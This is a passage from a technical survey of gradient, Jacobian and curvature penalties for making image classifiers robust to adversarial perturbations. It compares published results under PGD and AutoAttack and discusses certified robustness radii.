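The method gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm, which Hoffman and colleagues penalised, but taking the square root, as Jakubovitz and Giryes' loss does, would give an estimate that is slightly too small on average. Because the method relies on squares, it doesn't work for the sum of absolute entries, which Wu and Li penalised to defend against ℓ∞ attacks.

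Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had already used a random projection of the Jacobian. With 2,000 MNIST training images, the projection gave the same clean accuracy as the full Jacobian. Hoffman and colleagues compared the two methods on the full MNIST training set and found that, with batches of 100 images, one random direction gave nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty.

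#### Running time and robustness

With one random direction, training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and up to about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the penalty with two common regularisers: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its norms are averages over test images, and its CIFAR-10 figures come from a small convolutional network.

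| Regulariser | MNIST, clean | MNIST, Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Dropout gave the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also the largest Jacobian norm, so high accuracy on clean images says little about sensitivity.

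Hoffman and colleagues tested the networks with the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. They report that the penalty can typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial input without much loss of clean accuracy. As in Jakubovitz and Giryes' experiments, the Jacobian norm fell by much more than the distance rose, so part of the fall probably came from smaller logits.

On MNIST, the penalty alone did better than adversarial training, but the adversarial training was a weak baseline. It used FGSM with perturbations of at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against Carlini–Wagner, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD.

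Hoffman and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, once at each of three penalty strengths. The penalty improved accuracy under both attacks but not under random noise. They call these results preliminary. For some images, the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example at any distance. They had not tuned its settings, so it probably overestimates these networks' robustness.

### Finite differences

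The input-gradient penalty avoids the problem of many classes because the loss is a single number, but it still needs the second differentiation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) avoids the second differentiation too, by measuring the slope of the loss between two nearby points.

Their algorithm backpropagates once to find the input gradient g and divides it by its length to get a direction d. It then moves the image a short distance h along d and computes the loss there. The penalty is the squared slope:

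‖g‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

Training treats d as a constant, so it needs only one more ordinary backward pass to update the weights. For ℓ∞ attacks, Finlay and Oberman set d to sign(g)/√D, where D is the number of inputs. The slope along this direction is ‖g‖₁/√D, so the penalty is proportional to the squared ℓ1 norm of g.

Finite differences can also catch a bend that the gradient at x misses. Suppose the loss rises with slope 0.1 for a distance of 0.004 and with slope 2.1 after that. The exact gradient at x is 0.1. With h = 0.01, the value Finlay and Oberman used, the measured slope is

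(0.1 × 0.004 + 2.1 × 0.006) / 0.01 = 1.3

so the penalty is 169 times as large.

Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation for MNIST networks and 50% faster for CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images, each scored under the most successful of four attacks: PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier, which searches along the decision boundary. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class has one of the network's five highest logits.

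| Dataset and training | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 h |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 h |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 h |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 h |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 20.3 h |
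| ImageNet, gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% | 32.6 h |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% | 33.9 h |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training on CIFAR-10 as about 5% better than the penalty. That fits the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 was nearly 13 points better than the penalty at a budget of 8/255. The penalty had higher clean accuracy and took less than half the time.

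On ImageNet, the penalty made a large difference at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, would be lower still. Finlay and Oberman penalised the ℓ2 norm there, which suits ℓ2 attacks, so an ℓ1 penalty might have done better in this test. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one took too long.

### Why the activation function matters

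The penalty measures a slope, so training requires computing how each weight changes that slope. In a ReLU network, this computation misses part of the effect. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it doesn't exist. The computed gradient therefore includes how the slope changes with the weights of the active units, but not how it would change if a unit switched on or off.

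A single unit that computes ReLU(x + b), with x = 1 and b = −0.5, is on, and its slope with respect to x is 1. Lowering b below −1 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, so the penalty doesn't change b.

GeLU is a smooth alternative that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input. In the same unit, its slope is 0.87 and falls to 0.5 as b falls to −1, so the penalty pushes b down.

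Hoffman and colleagues derived the exact derivative of the Jacobian penalty for fully connected networks. Every term for the biases contains the activation's second derivative, which for ReLU is zero wherever it is defined. With ReLU, the penalty therefore never adjusts the biases directly, and the weights get only part of their gradient. That part still reduced the Jacobian norm of the ReLU network in their CIFAR-10 table from 115.1 to 4.0. But smaller weights in the last layer are enough to lower the norm by shrinking the logits, so training with ReLU may favour that over moving the decision boundary.

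Finite differences should reduce this problem. If a unit is off at x and on at x + hd, the difference between the two losses depends on the unit's bias, and ordinary backpropagation can capture that dependence. But few units switch over such a short distance, so this part of the gradient is noisy.

#### The same network with three activations

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured how much the choice of activation function matters. They replaced ReLU with GeLU or SiLU, both smooth functions, in copies of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After brief fine-tuning, they trained every version for 50 epochs with the same settings, using either an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient or adversarial training with three-step PGD. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

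| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the Jacobian penalty but only by one point with adversarial training. Unlike the penalty, adversarial training never differentiates a gradient, so it doesn't need the activation's second derivative.

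The ReLU network failed at a penalty strength that suited the smooth networks, but it might have been more accurate with a weaker penalty. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also used ReLU and became considerably more robust. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out gradient penalties for ReLU networks, but it may explain why earlier gradient penalties gave disappointing results.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and a very low initial learning rate. Without these, accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks.

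#### Results for a vision transformer

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate, normally use smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one, Swin-B, on ImageNet. They started from an ordinary pretrained network and computed the penalty by double backpropagation. Robust accuracy is again measured against AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
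|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time, without using any attacked images. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

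The attack seems to have been close to full strength, since doubling the iterations in every part of AutoAttack except Square Attack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points. Accuracy was 63.59% on adversarial inputs transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% under direct PGD, so there was no sign that the network's own gradients were misleading.

FGSM training, the other low-compute alternative, did worse. At epoch 57, the same architecture had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty didn't collapse in this way, even though the penalty also relies on the gradient at a single point.

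Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their ResNet-18 had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% with adversarial training.

Also penalising the gradient at attacked images adds little. One epoch of this training raised the adversarially trained Swin-B from 56.12% to 56.49%. Changing the gradient's direction instead of its size had a larger effect. A penalty that made the gradient of a likely class's logit resemble the edges in the image, without limiting the gradient's size, gave an ordinary network 35.02% accuracy at 4/255.

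### Recent variants and other uses

Most newer work in this area concerns noise and training stability rather than deliberate attacks. Like Gu and Rigazio (2014), *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalises the derivatives of individual layers, with the heaviest penalties on layers whose activations have the steepest slopes. Across 960 training runs on eight datasets, this method had the highest clean accuracy of the six options tested and ranked second in robustness to noise, behind spectral normalisation, which limits each layer's largest singular value.

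*RobustVLA* (2025) applies a gradient penalty to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It penalises the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation. This is the input-gradient penalty with the action in place of the correct class, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of actions. The method also caps the penalty. Above the cap the penalty is constant, so it gives no training signal to reduce the largest sensitivities.

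A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, often by feeding its own predictions back in. An error can therefore grow from step to step, much as a perturbation grows from layer to layer. In *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025), a Jacobian penalty helped a simulated walking robot learn faster when the model had to predict 100 steps ahead instead of 50. With the better of two penalty strengths, training converged about 100,000 steps sooner.

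*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses the Jacobian penalty on text, as one of the standard baselines for fine-tuning language models, alongside a version that also penalises second derivatives.

### Gradient penalties in quantized networks

Rounded activations cause the same problem for a developer using the Jacobian penalty as for an attacker. The true Jacobian of a fully rounded network is zero almost everywhere, so the exact penalty is also zero and has no effect. With the straight-through estimator, the penalty uses a substitute Jacobian, computed as if there were no rounding.

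The estimator's substitute slope misses the jumps caused by rounding. Suppose a 1-bit activation has levels 0 and 6, and the next layer multiplies it by 0.1. If the activation moves from 2.99 to 3.01, the substitute predicts an output change of 0.002, but the actual change is 0.6. Halving the weight halves both figures, so the penalty can still make the jump smaller. But it can't move the activation away from the rounding boundary, because the estimator's slope is always 1 and its second derivative is zero, as with ReLU. Finite differences through the real rounding don't easily solve this, because over a short distance they can give either zero or a very large slope, as they did in the ZOO attack.

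Alizadeh and colleagues avoided these difficulties by applying their ℓ1 penalty at full precision and rounding the network afterwards. The penalty covers the gradients with respect to the weights and activations, but not the input. The ℓ2 norm would be a poor substitute, because the ℓ1 norm of n numbers can be up to √n times as large. A network with a million weights could have a gradient with a small ℓ2 norm and still be very sensitive to rounding.

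The penalty raised the time per epoch for a ResNet-18 from 24 seconds to 3 minutes 29 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 33 minutes to 4 hours 45 minutes on ImageNet. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used it only for the last 15 epochs or for fine-tuning.

The penalty lets a developer train one network and round it to different precisions later. With 4-bit weights and activations, a VGG-like network had 11.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the penalty and 85.99% with it. Fine-tuning with the straight-through estimator gave 89.79% at this precision when the network was trained for 4 bits, but only 32.83% when it was trained with 8-bit weights.

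On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy at 6 bits from 63.80% to 66.39% but left it below 1% at 4 bits. A stronger penalty raised 4-bit accuracy to 55.32%, but full-precision accuracy fell from 69.70% to 64.02%.

The same penalty should also reduce sensitivity to the input. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the gradient at the first layer's output multiplied by that layer's derivative, so a small gradient at the output makes the input gradient small too, unless the layer's weights are large. Alizadeh and colleagues plotted random two-dimensional slices through the input space and found that, with the penalty, the prediction stayed the same over larger regions around the test images. They didn't attack the networks, and random slices can miss the most harmful direction, which an attacker would choose.

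## When small gradients at the data do not mean robustness

A gradient penalty measures slopes at the training images, but an attacker can move anywhere within the perturbation budget, and the slope may be much steeper a short distance away. Jakubovitz and Giryes's argument for their penalty has this gap. They bound the change in the logits between a clean and an attacked image using the Jacobian norm at some point on the line between them, but training penalises the norm at the clean image.

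On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty lowered the Jacobian's norm less at images perturbed by DeepFool than at clean ones. Jakubovitz and Giryes report that penalising the Jacobian at clean images still worked better than penalising it at perturbed images or wherever its norm is largest, and they left the reason to future work.

### Slope and curvature

A second-order expansion of the loss adds the missing term. For a small perturbation r,

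L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the input gradient, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. H describes how the gradient changes as the input moves, and its largest eigenvalue ν is the greatest curvature in any direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to estimate how far an attacker has to go. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the network changes its answer. If the expansion holds, the shortest successful ℓ2 perturbation has a length of at least

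(‖g‖₂ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖₂²) − 1)

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

Suppose c is 1, the slope is 0.1 and the curvature is 50. The first-order estimate of the distance is 1/0.1 = 10, which is 20 times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. But at distance r along the worst direction, the loss has risen by 0.1r + 25r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.198. The slope there is 10, up from 0.1.

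| Slope at the image | Curvature | First-order distance | Distance with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.198 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.81 |

Cutting the slope to a tenth of its value multiplies the first-order estimate by ten but lengthens the actual distance by only about 1%. Even with a slope of zero, the distance would be √(2c/ν) = 0.2. Cutting the curvature to a hundredth of its value instead makes the distance nine times as long.

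The formula describes more than a worst case, because gradients tend to point in directions of high curvature. For CIFAR-10 images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between the gradient and the high-curvature direction of 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

### What a smaller gradient can mean

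When training lowers the Jacobian norm at the images, the network may have become flat throughout the neighbourhood around each image or only at the images themselves, or its logits may have shrunk.

| | Jacobian norm at the image | Jacobian norm elsewhere within the budget | Gap between logits | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat neighbourhood | Smaller | Smaller | About the same | Longer |
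| Flat spot beside a steep slope | Smaller | Still large | About the same | About the same |
| Shrunken logits | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller in proportion | The same |

Dividing the logit gap by the Jacobian norm can detect shrunken logits, because shrinking them leaves this ratio unchanged. But the ratio is misleadingly high when the model's output is flat at the image and steep nearby. This flatness also masks the gradient, so an attack that starts from the image gets little guidance. Wu and Li point out that the input-gradient penalty can also be small merely because the loss is small.

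Comparing a one-step attack with an iterative one helps to find flat spots. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-18 at a budget of 4/255, and its accuracy was 38.0% under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%. The fine-tuned network is harder to fool, but the one-step attack works almost as well on it as the iterative one, because the gradient at the image still predicts how the loss changes nearby.

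One can also measure the bending itself. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀg|

This measure is the largest error in the linear prediction of the loss anywhere within the budget. A Wide ResNet was trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with only the number of PGD steps varying between training runs. It was tested with a multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds on an image if any attempt does.

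| PGD steps in training | Typical γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | About 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | About 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | About 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | About 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 is very large for a loss that equals 2.3 when a network gives ten classes equal probability. With one or two steps, training curved the loss surface enough to defeat the attack used in training but not a stronger one. From four steps on, the surface was close to linear, and further steps made almost no difference.

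### The input-gradient penalty under stronger attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived double backpropagation as a defence against adversarial inputs. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They attacked the networks with FGSM, with a targeted version of FGSM that steps towards a chosen wrong class, and with JSMA, but not with PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack.

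Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty strength by validation accuracy on FGSM inputs transferred from another network, and their method did best against transferred inputs. Penalised networks generally kept more accuracy than adversarially trained ones once the perturbations exceeded the 0.3 used in adversarial training. The advantage was much less clear under white-box attack, where they acknowledge that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable". Adversarial inputs computed on a penalised network also fooled all the other networks.

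They gave no accuracy figures for JSMA and the multi-step targeted attack, because the altered images often looked like the attacker's target class. Instead, they asked 11 people to label some of the images. On MNIST, people picked the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network and 2.0% of those that fooled the ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. A network has hardly made a mistake if an attacker has to draw a different digit to change its answer. But the study was small, left out adversarially trained networks, and doesn't show how often an attacker could fool each network within a small, fixed limit on changes to the image.

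*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) later tested the same penalty on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy under FGSM was 28.3%, about twice that of an ordinary network. It fell to 0.05% under five-step PGD and 0% under ten steps, because the penalty had flattened the loss at the images but hardly at all around them.

That network's clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's 95.0%, so the penalty was probably weak. Networks trained with the gradient penalties of Finlay and Oberman and of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had lower clean accuracy, but kept roughly 40% accuracy under stronger attacks at the same perturbation budget. A strong enough gradient penalty can therefore make gradients small around an image as well as at the image itself.

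### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. To test whether the lower curvature explains the resulting robustness, they developed CURE, a method that trains networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial images.

Because second derivatives at a single point miss the bends in a ReLU network, CURE compares gradients at two points a distance h apart:

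Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

Averaging ‖Hz‖₂² over random directions z would give the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, much as Hoffman and colleagues' random directions give the Jacobian norm. But only a few eigenvalues are large, and random directions mostly miss them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the direction of the gradient's sign, where the curvature tends to be high. The loss is

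L(x) + λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂², with z = sign(g) / ‖sign(g)‖₂

This method penalises the change in the gradient over a step of length h, not the gradient's size. Training raised h to 1.5 over the first five epochs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of that length changes every pixel value by about 7/255, nearly the whole perturbation budget. But the paper gives pixel values on the 0–255 scale, where the same step would be 255 times smaller relative to the pixel range, so it's uncertain how far from the image the penalty reached.

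After ordinary training, they trained the networks for another 20 epochs with the penalty. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong training attack. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
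| Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide ResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one, a Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet also did well in checks for gradient masking. Its accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under SPSA, which should be the weaker attack.

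Low curvature accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this surprising, since an influential earlier explanation for networks' vulnerability was that they are too linear.

### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin and colleagues turned their measure γ into a penalty. By its definition, no perturbation δ within the budget can raise the loss above

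L(x) + |δᵀg| + γ(ε, x)

At each training step they use a few steps of gradient search to find the perturbation δ* at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and they minimise

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀg|

The search resembles an ordinary training attack, but it looks for the point where the loss bends most instead of where it is highest. The networks use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the method assumes a smooth loss.

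The last term can be left out, for a reason that also explains why CURE works without limiting the slope. The cross-entropy loss is never negative. If a perturbation δ raises the loss along a nearly straight line, the opposite perturbation lowers it by about as much, and it can't fall below zero:

0 ≤ L(x − δ) ≤ L(x) − δᵀg + γ

So δᵀg is at most L(x) + γ, and the loss anywhere within the budget is at most 2L(x) + 2γ. If L(x) and γ are both 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4, and the correct class keeps a probability of at least 67%. A loss that is low at the image and nearly linear around it therefore can't be steep. Linearity is harmful only when the slope is also steep, which is consistent with the older explanation.

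Qin and colleagues derived a related limit differently and tested it by training with γ alone. The network trained with two search steps kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network given two-step adversarial training again fell to 0%.

They compared the full method with others on a 40-layer Wide ResNet, using softplus in every network. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

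| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Local linearity | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

The adversarially trained network has the highest accuracy under the untargeted attack. The stronger attack lowers its accuracy by 5.5 points but lowers the local-linearity network's by only 2.1, so the local-linearity network is then more accurate. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients slightly.

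On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained for local linearity with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy. Adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7% and 69.2%, and took 36 hours on the same hardware, compared with 7 for local-linearity training. These figures come from 1,000 images and the untargeted attack, since trying all 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, robust accuracy was about 6% with either method, and clean accuracy was 51.2% with local-linearity training and 64.1% with adversarial training.

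### Training gradients to resemble images

When displayed as a picture, the input gradient of an adversarially trained network looks roughly like the object in the image, while that of an ordinary network looks like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether training a network to have picture-like gradients would make it robust. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

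For each training image, JARN computes the input gradient of the loss, which Chan and colleagues call the Jacobian. A small adaptor layer rescales it to the range of pixel values. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these gradients from real training images, while the classifier learns to classify correctly and to produce gradients that the discriminator misclassifies as images. Chan and colleagues also added random noise of up to the full budget to the training images. They used JARN only for the last quarter of training, and an epoch took less than a third as long as with seven-step adversarial training.

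The theoretical support is weak. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the first-order distance to the decision boundary is at most the alignment between gradient and image plus another term. Greater alignment can raise this upper bound without increasing the distance, and a first-order distance ignores curvature.

Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were as follows.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
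|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| JARN and FGSM training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Adversarial, 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

Random noise alone accounts for nearly half of JARN's 15.5% accuracy under 20 attack steps. More importantly, JARN's accuracy nearly halves each time the number of steps doubles and shows no sign of levelling off, so 15.5% can't be its robust accuracy.

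Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking with transferred inputs and found that white-box attacks were stronger, as they should be if gradients are not masked. But 20-step inputs computed on another JARN network, trained from different starting weights, reduced accuracy to 17.4%. The white-box attack lowered accuracy by only two more points, which suggests that it was much weaker than it could have been.

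### The same methods under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks when they introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their list includes CURE, local linearity and JARN, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The row for adversarial training refers to the network of Madry and colleagues.

| Method | Clean | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
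|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| CURE, Wide ResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Local linearity | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| JARN | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |

Both CURE networks lose about as much as the adversarially trained one, so most of their measured robustness was real. The local-linearity network is the only one of the 49 whose reported figure AutoAttack did not lower. Qin and colleagues had tested it with an attack of 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

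JARN on its own gives almost no robustness. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD reduced accuracy to 2.06% with 100 steps, so the gradients were usable and Chan and colleagues' 20 steps were too few to exploit them. Square Attack left accuracy at 71.43%, so comparing white-box with gradient-free attacks would not have revealed the problem. The AutoAttack figure doesn't cover the version of JARN with FGSM training, whose 46.7% remains untested against a stronger attack. The idea behind JARN may still be useful, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gained some robustness on ImageNet by making gradients resemble image edges.

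### What a guarantee needs

CURE and local linearity regularisation check the neighbourhood of each training image only along one direction or through a short search, so they can miss points where the gradient is large. Their results also aren't certain to hold for new images. A guarantee needs a limit on the gradient at every point the attacker can reach.

A Lipschitz constant gives such a limit. With an ℓ2 constant of K, the gap between two logits changes by at most √2 K times the length of the perturbation, so when the correct logit leads every other by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than

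r = m / (√2 K)

can change the prediction. This length is the certified radius. A flat spot can't inflate it, because K covers the steep places too. Shrinking the logits can't inflate it either, because m and K shrink together.

The certificate is useful only if K is provably small. With a margin of 10 and K = 1, the certified radius is 7.1. If each of 28 layers contributes a factor of 1.2, the bound on K is 165 and the radius falls to 0.043, less than a tenth of the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Networks built for certification therefore constrain every layer exactly, whereas defensive quantization only regularises flattened kernels towards the constraint.

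A proven limit on curvature can improve the certificate. Let a be the slope of the gap at the image and ν a limit on its curvature that holds everywhere. After a perturbation of length r, the gap is at least m − ar − νr²/2. Setting this bound to zero and solving for r gives the second-order formula from the beginning of the section, with m in place of c and a in place of ‖g‖₂. The formula now gives a guaranteed radius instead of an estimate. For m = 1, a = 0.8 and ν = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.96, while the Lipschitz certificate with K = 1 gives 0.71.

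*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute such a limit layer by layer. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvature bound for the network is the sum of the layers' bounds. The layers must be smooth, because the slope of a ReLU network jumps from one linear piece to the next, so its curvature has no finite limit. The paper also proposes adding a term to the training loss that rewards large certified radii on correctly classified images.

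Croce and Hein's comparison includes one network with a robustness proof, though it is for MNIST and the method was designed for ℓ∞ perturbations. Zhang and colleagues trained the network so that its robustness could be verified, and proved that at least 93.32% of test digits withstand every perturbation of up to 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%. The network classifies 98.38% of clean digits correctly, about one point less than the best network without a proof in the comparison. The loss of clean accuracy is likely to be larger on CIFAR-10, where even adversarial training, which provides no proof, lowers it by several points.

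### When the penalty and the attack use different norms

A certificate or penalty in one norm may protect poorly against an attack in another. Suppose the gradient of the logit gap for an MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of 1. An ℓ2 penalty is the same whether the gradient is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, with entries of 1/28, or concentrated in a single pixel. But to first order, an ℓ∞ attack of a given size can change the gap 28 times as much when the gradient is spread evenly.

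| Attack | Change in the gap, spread gradient | Change in the gap, concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 1 | 0.036 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

This fits the MNIST result that the Jacobian penalty was less effective than the input-gradient penalty against JSMA, which changes one pixel at a time. Applying the Jacobian penalty to the whole network worked better against FGSM, while applying it only to the layers up to the second-to-last worked better against JSMA.

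Certified radii don't carry over well to other norms either. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 2.3/255 per value if every value in the image changes at once. It also doesn't cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, which is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.
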